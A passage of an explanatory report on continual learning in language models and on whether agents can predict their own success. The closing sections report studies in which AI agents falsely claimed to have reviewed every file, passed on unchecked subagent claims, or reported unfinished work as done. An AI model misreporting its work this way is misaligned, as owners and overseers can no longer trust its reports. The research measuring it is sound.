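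Most tasks have several acceptable answers. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to one correct answer, 0.1 to a second correct answer and 0.4 to a wrong one. Training it only on its own correct answers raises the first to 0.83 and the second to 0.17. Training it to imitate a textbook that always uses the second answer raises that answer to 1. Both methods make the model always right, but the textbook changes it far more. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*), where *Q* is the old distribution and *P* the new one. It is 0.51 for the model trained on its own answers and 2.30 for the one trained on the textbook.

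Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. They then tested whether this divergence predicts forgetting. They trained a small network that could already recognise clothes to tell odd digits from even ones, and its KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes. That figure is for the divergence with *P* and *Q* exchanged; the version above accounted for 93%. The distance the weights had moved was a much poorer predictor, accounting for only 58% even when changes that mattered for the old task were given more weight, as in EWC. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

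Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from wrong answers, which might have explained the result. Shenfeld and colleagues tested four methods to separate this effect from that of the answers used in training. They found that the choice of answers matters more than the method of training on them. Training on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, preserved old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. Training on outside answers caused more forgetting, with or without wrong examples to avoid. The researchers also calculated the set of digit labels closest to what the network already did, and imitating those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

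This has an obvious limit. A model can't learn a fact from its own attempts if the fact never turns up among them, and reinforcement learning also needs some way to score the answers. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, get round both problems by using one model as teacher and student. The teacher sees the question together with an expert's example answer, and the student sees only the question. Training goes as follows:

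1. The student writes an answer.
2. At each token, the system compares the student's probabilities with those of the teacher, which has read the example.
3. Gradient descent moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is the KL divergence between the student, π(· | *x*), and the teacher, π(· | *x*, *c*), where *x* is the question, *c* is the example and π gives the model's probabilities for its output. Because the teacher is the same model with a longer prompt, its answers stay fairly close to what the student would write.

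Shenfeld and colleagues checked the teacher on a tool-use test with a 7-billion-weight model. The model solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when given an example for each. To check that it wasn't just copying the examples, they read 50 of its reasoning traces and found them all valid. The teacher was also closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples in the usual way. When they trained one model on three tasks in a row using self-distillation, it learned each task and kept the others, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it lost each task as it started on the next.

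The method takes more compute than ordinary fine-tuning because the model generates an answer at every step. It also depends on how well the model can use an example in its context window. If the teacher misinterprets the example, the student is trained on that error. *iSDFT* (2026) adds that the original method trains the student to match the teacher completely, which favours new learning over stability as far as the method allows.

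Another way to make new material more familiar to a model is to rewrite it. *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) attaches a familiar procedure to each training example. An equation, for instance, comes with instructions to rewrite the relation, isolate the variable, solve and check. On a series of four maths subjects, this cut forgetting in a 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 42.41 to 7.10 points.

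The recast model may have forgotten less mainly because it had learned less. The reported scores imply that ordinary fine-tuning reached about 64% on average across the first three subjects before losing most of it, while recasting never got above about 36%. The recast model finished with an average of 25.1% over the four subjects, slightly below the 26.3% it scored with no training. In a Llama model of the same size, which did learn a good deal from the series, recasting reduced forgetting only from 4.39 to 4.09 points.

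### Updating few weights, or updating them at different speeds

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) tests a model with a large table of memory slots built into some of its layers. The model uses only a few slots for each input. To teach it a new fact, training changes only the slots that the model uses heavily for that fact and rarely for ordinary text. This restores some of the safety of a lookup table, where adding an entry leaves the others unchanged, while the rest of the network still generalises. After the model had learned a set of new facts, its score on an older question-answering test fell by 11%, compared with 71% when training used a low-rank adapter and 89% when it could change every weight. The adapter result shows that training a small number of weights isn't enough to prevent forgetting. The sparse method requires the developer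 to build the memory layers into the model beforehand.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a network whose parts learn at different speeds. Parts that update often hold recent material, and parts that update rarely hold what should last. The similarity to the hippocampus and neocortex is deliberate. Google's "sleep" proposal of 2026 adds a separate phase in which the model moves recent memories into longer-lasting weights.

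Test-time training updates some of a model's weights while it reads its input. The model treats the input as a small training set, predicts parts of it and takes gradient steps to reduce its errors. This can help with a long or unusual document. But many such systems discard the weight changes when the document ends, so the learning doesn't last, and a user who corrects the model on Monday would have to correct it again on Tuesday.

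### Networks that stop learning

A network that keeps all its old skills can still fail at continual learning if it loses the ability to learn new ones. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a deep network on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which required telling two kinds of picture apart. With standard training, the network did well at first but gradually got worse at each new task, until it learned no better than a shallow network.

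A new network starts with small random weights, so its units compute many different features that gradient descent can build on. Long training reduces this variety. Some units stop responding to any input, others come to duplicate each other, and many weights grow so large that updates of ordinary size hardly affect them.

Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which keeps restoring variety among the network's units. The algorithm estimates each unit's usefulness from the size of its output and its outgoing weights, and every so often replaces one of the least useful units with a new random one. The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so adding it doesn't initially change the network's output, and the algorithm doesn't replace it until it has had time to become useful. Networks trained this way kept learning throughout the experiments.

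Loss of plasticity is perhaps the closest to a design-level limit of the weaknesses covered so far, because plain backpropagation has no mechanism for renewing units. Yet a small addition to the learning rule removed it in these tests, which suggests that even a limit built into the design can be easy to fix.

Sutton, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, and Javed claimed in 2026 that forgetting is curable too. Continual backpropagation gives this claim little direct support, because its tests measured how well networks learned new tasks, not how well they remembered old ones. Replacing a unit that seems useless today could also erase something an old task needed. The experiments with replay and on-policy training give better support, since networks in them still learn by gradient descent but forget much less.

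### Which methods have worked on the largest models

There is little public evidence from frontier models. Mixing in old data has the best record, since it was used to train InstructGPT, which was among the most capable models of its day. Hu and colleagues tested low-rank adapters on a model of the same size, but they trained it on single tasks and did not test whether it retained a long series of them. Frontier developers also use a great deal of reinforcement learning, but the evidence that it causes less forgetting comes from models with 3 and 7 billion weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal say the effect at frontier scale is unknown.

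The published tests of EWC, progressive networks, sparse memory fine-tuning, Nested Learning and continual backpropagation used networks far smaller than frontier models. Developers may have tried these methods privately on their largest models. An outsider who wants to know whether a particular frontier model can learn safely would have to test it.

### Models that edit their own weights

In all these methods, people decide what the model should learn and how. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that lets the model make some of these decisions. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material, such as a list of things that follow from the text. Ordinary fine-tuning on this material then changes the weights. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for material that helps it later answer questions about the passage without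 seeing it. Accuracy on these questions reached 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But SEAL didn't prevent forgetting, and the model got worse at questions about earlier passages as it learned more.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) updated a model's weights without gradient descent. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, its own graded answers to practice maths problems and a programming environment where it could read and change a copy of its weights. The model could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. In the main series of eight sessions, the software also tested each finished edit on problems the model had never seen, and the model then chose whether to submit the edit.

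It withdrew in five of the eight sessions. The three edits it submitted had these results on 490 new problems, where the unedited model scored 57.2%:

| Session | Edit | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting sharply in 7 layers | 57.8% | +0.5 points, within chance |
| 2 | Weakened one direction in the last layer's output | 61.3% | +4.0 points |
| 8 | Raised the session 1 setting slightly in 48 layers | 63.8% | +6.6 points |

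The changes are calculated from unrounded scores. The session 2 edit subtracted the direction five times, which reversed it rather than just weakening it.

The gains Fan and colleagues report over eight sessions don't build on one another, because every session started from the original weights and each submitted edit replaced the one before. They describe a model that only gets better, but three unrelated edits would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. The model probably didn't get much better at maths. It often failed because it ran out of tokens before giving an answer, sometimes repeating one sentence hundreds of times. After the best edit, the share of unfinished answers fell from 33.6% to 26.1%, which is enough to account for the whole gain. Reducing unfinished answers is useful, but it is very different from learning a new subject, and maths scores can't show whether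 the edit harmed other skills.

In a second experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with noise, after which the copy solved nothing. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix from its extreme values and capped them, but it also capped large values in 19 healthy matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping the faulty matrix alone would have brought it to 55.0%, so most of the remaining loss came from capping the healthy ones.

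Fan and colleagues also argue that the ability emerges with scale, because versions with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights made no edit or broke themselves. But in *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) raised the best accuracy of a version with only 0.8 billion weights from 11.8% to 62.2% on school maths and from 7.0% to 32.2% on harder problems. They offered it a fixed menu of edits and kept those that raised its practice scores. Fan's smaller models may therefore have failed partly because they had to write their own code. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) found no independent replication of the 27-billion-weight result by 26 November 2026, and *Self-WSP* isn't one, since it used a different model and procedure.

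Ling and colleagues' small model showed little sign of understanding its edits. When the menu listed the layers in order, 62% of its valid edits went to the first layer. Its stated reason for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", a sentence from a maths problem it had just seen. In one comparison on school maths, random edits did as well as the model's own (32.8% against 31.9%), although they did worse on the harder problems. Further rounds of editing helped only in lucky runs. An editor that kept its original weights did about as well as one that changed along with the model it was editing, so getting better at maths hadn't made the model better at improving itself.

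## Learning through notes and context instead of weights

A frozen model can also get better with practice if the software around it keeps a record of what happened. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers both ways of learning with one rule:

(*θ*, *s*) becomes *U*(*θ*, *s*, *e*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *s* for everything the system stores outside them, *e* for new experience and *U* for the update method. Replay, adapters and other forms of continued training change *θ*. A frozen model can only change *s*, so anything it learns has to be in the context window when it's needed.

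The simplest form is in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from the text it is given. If a shop shows a model three stock codes with their shelf labels, the model will usually label a fourth in the same style. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in-context learning on a wide range of tasks.

From 2023, developers built agents (models that act through tools over many steps) that save lessons for later. *CLIN* (2023) describes one that did tasks in a simulated world, such as growing a plant, and improved over repeated attempts without any change to its weights. The agent beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned from written reflections, by 23 points. Its saved lessons raised its first-attempt scores by 4 points in new environments and 13 points on new tasks.

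### A week on an unfamiliar codebase

Suppose a company asks an agent with a frozen model to spend a week fixing bugs in its billing program.

On Monday the agent needs a dozen commands to find the invoice code, and it learns from a failed test that one module stores prices in pence and another in pounds. All of this is still in the context window that afternoon, so the agent goes straight to the right file.

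On Tuesday the context window fills up, and the software replaces the conversation with a summary that the model writes. The summary lists the fixed and remaining bugs. It doesn't explain why the agent added an odd-looking line that clears a cache before calculating tax, and an hour later the agent deletes the line as clutter. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, describes the same kind of mistake in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard on together, because the summary left out the reason for the optimisation.

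How much the agent loses when its context window fills depends partly on the software. *Context Language Models* (2026) compared a new way of managing a full window with the kind of summary written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the same 27-billion-weight model, the new method scored 73.7% on one set of coding tasks and summaries scored 67.0%. On another set, the two methods did equally well.

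On Wednesday the agent starts a new session with an empty context window. It still has a file of notes with the test command, a map of the main folders and a warning about the pence. It has lost everything it didn't write down, such as the repairs it tried and rejected. Writing good notes takes some self-modelling, since the agent has to predict what it won't know in its next session.

By Thursday the notes are too long to load in full, so the software retrieves a few for each job. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) describes a typical system. After each task, the system stores a summary of the problem, the solution, the reasoning, the tools and whether the attempt succeeded. It turns the summary into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For each new task, it searches with the task's description and puts the closest matches at the top of the prompt,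 up to a fixed length.

Thursday's bug report is about Norwegian customers seeing the wrong total. The search returns three notes about translation and misses the warning about pence. The warning is still on the disk, but the agent can't use it, just as Zheng and colleagues' model still stored invented birthdays that it could no longer produce. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that external memory still faces the stability-plasticity dilemma for this reason, since old and new experiences compete for the same limited space in the context window.

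Suppose an agent has a note from Monday about where the invoice code is, and a colleague moves the code on Friday. The agent then retrieves the note and edits a file that the program no longer uses. Perfect storage doesn't prevent this mistake, because the note is out of date.

After five days the agent has some useful notes, but its weights haven't changed. If someone deletes the notes, it will have to learn the codebase again.

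### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measure how much this kind of memory helps. They released the benchmark in June 2026 with six tasks, each a sequence of related problems, or instances. Every task has a hidden structure that a model can't know from its training but can discover as it works:

| Task | Instances | What there is to discover | What counts |
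|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in two Python projects | 19 | Where code and tests are, and how to run them | Few steps per bug fixed |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true channels |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | Factors shared by five differently coded studies | Improvement on the study's average |
| Querying a database | 40 | Obscure names and units, some of which change halfway | Few queries per correct answer |
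| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of three kinds of opponent | Profit |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Stable growth rates by product and city | Small forecast errors |

That makes 301 instances. Two or three experts in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience ought to help.

A high score alone doesn't show learning, since a strong model may do well from the start. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory and once with a reset before every instance. The gain on an instance is the reward with memory minus the reward without it. To average over tasks with different scoring scales, they calculate

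normalised gain = (*S* − *N*)/(*M* − *N*),

where *S* is the system's average reward with memory, *N* is its average reward without memory and *M* is the highest possible average. The result is the share of the available improvement that the system achieved. The leaderboard ranks systems by a different figure:

normalised reward = (*S* − *G*)/(*M* − *G*),

where *G* is the average reward of one fixed reference system, GPT-5.4 without memory.

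A model's normalised gain can therefore exceed its normalised reward, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's does on the bug-fixing task. Its total reward was 9.755 with memory and 7.050 without, out of a possible 19, so its normalised gain is 2.705/11.95, or 22.6%. But GPT-5.4 scored 9.450 without memory, so Sonnet's normalised reward is 0.305/9.55, or 3.2%. Most of Sonnet's improvement only brought it up to GPT-5.4's score without memory.

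Asawa and colleagues tested five models in twelve combinations with different memory systems. Plain context keeps the whole history in the window for as long as it fits. With a notepad, the model keeps updating a set of notes, which it sees again at the next step. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after each instance. Claude Code and Codex hold one long conversation and compress it as it grows. These are the results for the two models that the researchers tested with several systems:

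| Memory | Model | Reward | Gain (95% interval) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27.2 |
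| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |

The overall ranking supports Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that plain context beats systems built specifically to manage memory, and ACE looks especially poor for its price. But Mem0 gained as much as plain context with the same model, and several intervals overlap. Plain context earned the highest reward on only two of the six tasks, radio monitoring and patient survival. On bug fixing, ACE had the highest reward and Mem0 had the largest gain, while four of the twelve combinations did worse with memory than without it.

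Memory hurt performance most in poker. Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) over 120 hands when it treated each hand separately, but only 115 when it kept a notepad.

Two failures show that a system can have the right information and still not benefit from it. In the sales task, an agent decided it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and made its next forecast flat, at about 230 a year. When that forecast scored slightly lower, it forecast growth of 16% a year for the same bed, reaching 580. It was overfitting to the latest result and ignoring what it had already seen of long-run demand. In the survival task, an agent found on its fifteenth study that the data didn't cover 28 of the 36 patient groups. Earlier studies had measured the missing variables, but the agent didn't use them and gave all 28 groups the same estimates.

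The researchers also measured gain separately for the first instance after each change of conditions, when only older experience can help. ACE and plain context, both with GPT-5.4, showed almost no gain on these first instances. Most of what they learned came from repeated practice under the same conditions.

The 25% gain should be judged knowing that no one could reach the maximum, which would require solving every bug in a single step on the bug-fixing task and answering every question without running a query on the database task. A human score would be a better comparison, and according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page, work on one is under way for some of the tasks. In late November 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard still listed only the original twelve combinations.

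### Other tests, and newer models

A correct note can still do harm if the software retrieves it for the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this on a series of code repairs from several families of problem, keeping the stored skills fixed and changing only which tasks could retrieve them. That change alone determined whether a skill that was useful within its own family raised or lowered the overall score. Wang (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, similarly found that gains from repeated rounds of agent improvement built on one another only when the process also checked that earlier abilities still worked.

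Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier tests string tasks together without much analysis of how the tasks relate. If an agent fails to improve over such a series, it may be bad at learning, or the earlier tasks may have taught nothing useful for the later ones. Their Ohio State University benchmark, *AgentCL*, uses series of coding, research and reasoning tasks designed to show whether an agent reuses relevant experience and combines what it learned from separate tasks.

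The short name of Asawa and colleagues' benchmark, CL-Bench, is easily confused with CL-bench, an unrelated test by Tencent and Fudan University. According to Epoch AI, the Tencent and Fudan test puts new material in the context window, such as the laws of a fictional country, and the model has to apply it. Its 1,899 tasks measure how well a model learns from what it has just been given, but they don't test whether the model improves over a series of jobs.

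*Continual Learning Exam* tests newer models on 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent has to pass one level to reach the next. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of the 600 levels and completing all five in 23.3% of tasks, even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback. It passed the first level in 86% of tasks, and the next four in 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the tasks in which it reached them. The main reason agents rarely finish a task is that they have to pass five hard levels in a row, so these figures don't show that Claude Code forgot its earlier work.

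The researchers acknowledge that they didn't run a version with the memory reset before each task, so we can't tell from the scores how much experience helped. The choice of agent program did matter a great deal. The same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with OpenClaw, although memory may not account for the whole difference. *ContinualSkillBench* tested agents on five series of 100 related tasks and found that working through them in order generally helped, though how much varied greatly between models and subjects.

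### Whether notes and context are enough

Patel's *Dwarkesh Podcast* essay argues that written instructions are no substitute for learning from practice. He had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips, and rated them five out of ten. A human editor who starts at that level gets better by noticing small things and learning what the audience likes, but the model doesn't improve, however much its user rewrites the instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away, and giving written advice to the next student, who has never touched the instrument. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with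 him that the problem is important.

AI developers pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel (2025) argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this would be a waste of effort if the developers were close to a system that learns like a person. But they might also pay for such training because customers want the skills now.

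Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a February 2026 interview that continual learning may not be needed. One reason to agree is how much a long context could hold. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of relevant text a day, a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 working days of it without summaries. Nathan Lambert, in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, goes further and argues that the kind of learning Patel describes doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress.

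Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied below Patel's essay that the bottleneck is usually something other than learning on the job. He said that models at that time did worse at software engineering than people given three hours for a task, which is too little time for such learning to matter much. He thought the models failed mostly because they were poor agents or got confused.

Patel's own experience partly supports the case for learning through context. He found that after he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one. So it could learn his taste from context, but it lost this when the session ended. Keeping the full corrections would preserve more than a summary does. It would also make the saxophone comparison less apt, because the next session could read every earlier attempt and what was wrong with it.

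*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* raises a deeper objection, which is that learning from evidence can only select among the hypotheses a learner is able to consider. If the right idea is far outside those hypotheses, a bigger context window won't help. This matters most for work that needs new concepts, and much less for learning where a company keeps its invoices.

Continual Learning Bench suggests that a bigger context window isn't enough for ordinary work either. Its agents overreacted to the latest result and failed to use relevant evidence they had already seen. A longer context would let them store more evidence but wouldn't correct these errors of judgement. The benchmark does show gains on sales forecasting and database queries, so notes and context probably suffice for jobs whose lessons are easy to state and check. There is much less evidence that they suffice for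 jobs like Patel's editing, where the lessons are matters of taste and take months to learn.

### Applying the four questions to forgetting

1. Design: partly. Plain gradient descent does nothing to prevent forgetting, but storing knowledge in weights doesn't make it inevitable.
2. Scale: probably less as models grow, although the evidence comes mainly from very small models.
3. Training: no. Replay and training on the model's own answers prevent most of the loss in published tests.
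4. Scaffold: to a useful extent. Notes and context can supply facts and procedures without touching the weights, but an agent may fail to find them or apply them in the wrong place.

Developers can avoid most catastrophic forgetting if they pay for the extra computation, so it is not a design-level limit. This conclusion would need revising if the remedies failed on frontier models, or if small losses built up over hundreds of updates. There is little public evidence on either point.

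A buyer can measure how much a frozen model gains from experience by giving the agent a month of real jobs in order, once with its memory and once with the memory wiped before each job. The comparison should include results for individual jobs as well as the average, since the same notes can speed up one job and spoil another.

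## Testing whether a model knows what it can do

A month of real jobs can also show how well an agent predicts its own results. The tester asks the agent for its probability of success before each job, at fixed points during the work and at the end, then compares the answers with what happened. An owner could use the first answer to decide whether to give the agent the job, the middle ones to decide whether to stop it, and the last to decide whether somebody should check the result.

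A model must give its first prediction of whether it will succeed before it attempts the task. A reasoning model can solve a short problem in its hidden reasoning before it gives that prediction, so in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) turned this reasoning off when they tested models on short tasks.

### Scoring the predictions

Suppose an agent estimates a 90% chance of success on each of five jobs and succeeds at three. On each of five other jobs it estimates a 70% chance, and it succeeds at one. Its average confidence is 80% and its success rate is 40%.

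- A calibration curve plots the success rate against stated confidence. This agent's curve has two points, 60% success at 90% confidence and 20% success at 70%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of jobs. Here the gaps are 0.3 and 0.5, so the ECE is 0.40.
- The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *z*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *z* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. A success at 90% adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a failure at 90% adds 0.81. The agent's score is 0.37, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.
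- Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. The usual measure, AUROC, takes every pair of one success and one failure and counts how often the success had the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. The agent has 24 such pairs, with 12 in the right order, 10 ties and 2 in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5.

Now suppose the agent gains 1 for each success and loses 1 for each failure. A job with success probability *p* is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so it is worth taking only if *p* is above 50%. At 80% confidence the agent expects to gain 0.6 per job. At its true rate of 40% it loses 0.2. Two other ways of answering would have done better on the same ten jobs:

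| Answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Jobs taken | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70%, as given | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 10 | −2 |
| 40% for every job | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% and 20%, corrected from past results | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 5 | +1 |

An agent that succeeds at 40% of its jobs and estimates a 40% chance of success for every job is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't distinguish the jobs it will complete from the ones it will fail. Of the agents compared, only the one whose overconfidence has been corrected makes a profit, because its estimates are calibrated and also separate likely successes from likely failures. An owner with a record of past results can correct overconfidence with simple arithmetic, but rescaling the estimates can't improve how they rank the jobs.

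### Knowing whether it can answer

Early evidence on simple questions was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models were well calibrated when choosing between lettered options, meaning that the probability they gave an option was close to how often it was right. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse.

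They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Each model answered every training question 30 times and learned to predict the share it got right. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia questions it hadn't seen.

A model could predict its own results well by judging how hard a question is for anyone, without knowing anything about itself. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each predicted its own results somewhat better than the other's, so the predictions relied on some self-knowledge, though not much.

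The wording of the question also affects the result. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes a model that answered "lignite" when asked which coal is brown and fibrous, but answered that it didn't know when the question began with "Do you know the answer?" On another question, it answered that it didn't know when asked directly, but made up a detailed answer when asked whether it knew.

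### Knowing facts about its own situation

The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests a different kind of self-knowledge. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), it has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. Models have to report facts about themselves, recognise their own writing, work out where they are running and follow instructions that depend on knowing what they are. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that none of this requires a model to simulate its own behaviour, so a high score wouldn't show that the model can predict how well it will do on a new task.

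Some models can't reliably give even their own names. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lacked a clear sense of which model they were. Four reasoning models did better, giving the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but they never named the exact model. A developer can easily fix this by putting the model's name in its instructions, but nobody can write out everything a model is able to do.

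### Predicting success on longer work

Barkan and colleagues offered models the same bet as in the ten-job example. Each model saw nine programming contracts, one after another, and could review its earlier contracts and their results. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and the model had a 50% chance of succeeding. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could do would average 50 cents per contract offered.

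Every model remained overconfident, even after repeated failures. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned to accept only about half the time, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profits stayed at about zero. All the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, so it was their poor estimates that cost them money.

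The researchers then gave ten models nearly 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models progressed through each task. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

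Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They asked a separate agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, to estimate the chance of success. Before the work started, this agent could read the code but not run or change it. Afterwards it reviewed the finished fix, and in a further test it had to look for bugs before giving a number. Each cell below gives the overconfidence in percentage points, followed by the AUROC:

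| Model | Actual success | Before | After | After a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35, 0.62 | 39, 0.58 | 26, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77, 0.53 | 55, 0.51 | 40, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37, 0.64 | 34, 0.55 | 20, 0.64 |

Seeing the finished fix didn't help the models tell their successes from their failures, and may have made them slightly worse at it, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Always answering with each model's average success rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20, where lower is better. The three models' best scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, so an owner would have done better using the average than the models' own estimates.

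The bug search sometimes found a real fault. One fix added a single line so that a library catalogue would return a missing identifier, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still drop the identifier, and gave the fix, which did fail, a 25% chance. But bug searches cost more than twice as much ($0.52 per task against $0.23), and they lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by about the same amount on good and bad fixes. Rescaling that model's ordinary estimates brought its ECE to 0.01, far better than the bug search's 0.30. But the rescaled estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so they can't be much more useful than answering 35% every time.

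Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of the chance of success partway through the work. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell by similar amounts whether the attempt was going to succeed or fail. Stopping whenever confidence dropped would therefore have ended attempts that were going to succeed. Barkan and colleagues had found that confidence rose in the Sonnet models. The results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an observer, but the tasks and models also differed.

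Smaller models are often worse at judging what they can do. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the descriptions alone. GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, by 38. Both lowered their predictions on a harder set of tasks, but their success rates fell further.

### Claims of finished work

A user can check an agent's report of what it did against the record of its actions. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service. All the files fitted in the context window, and reading a single distinctive line counted as looking at a file, but the agents still missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

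Missing a file matters less if the agent admits it. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs the agent falsely claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the files it had missed. Claude Opus 5 looked at every file in 39 of 100 runs, admitted a gap in 25 and falsely claimed a full review in the other 36. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at every file in 41 and admitted a gap in only 3. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had looked at every file.

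Developers report the same problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and says Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them (subagents are helper agents it has started). OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

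Some false reports come from a missed detail at the end of otherwise sound work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the change request it was supposed to update was never updated.

Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. Limited time for checking is therefore better spent on claims of success.

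### Where the overconfidence comes from

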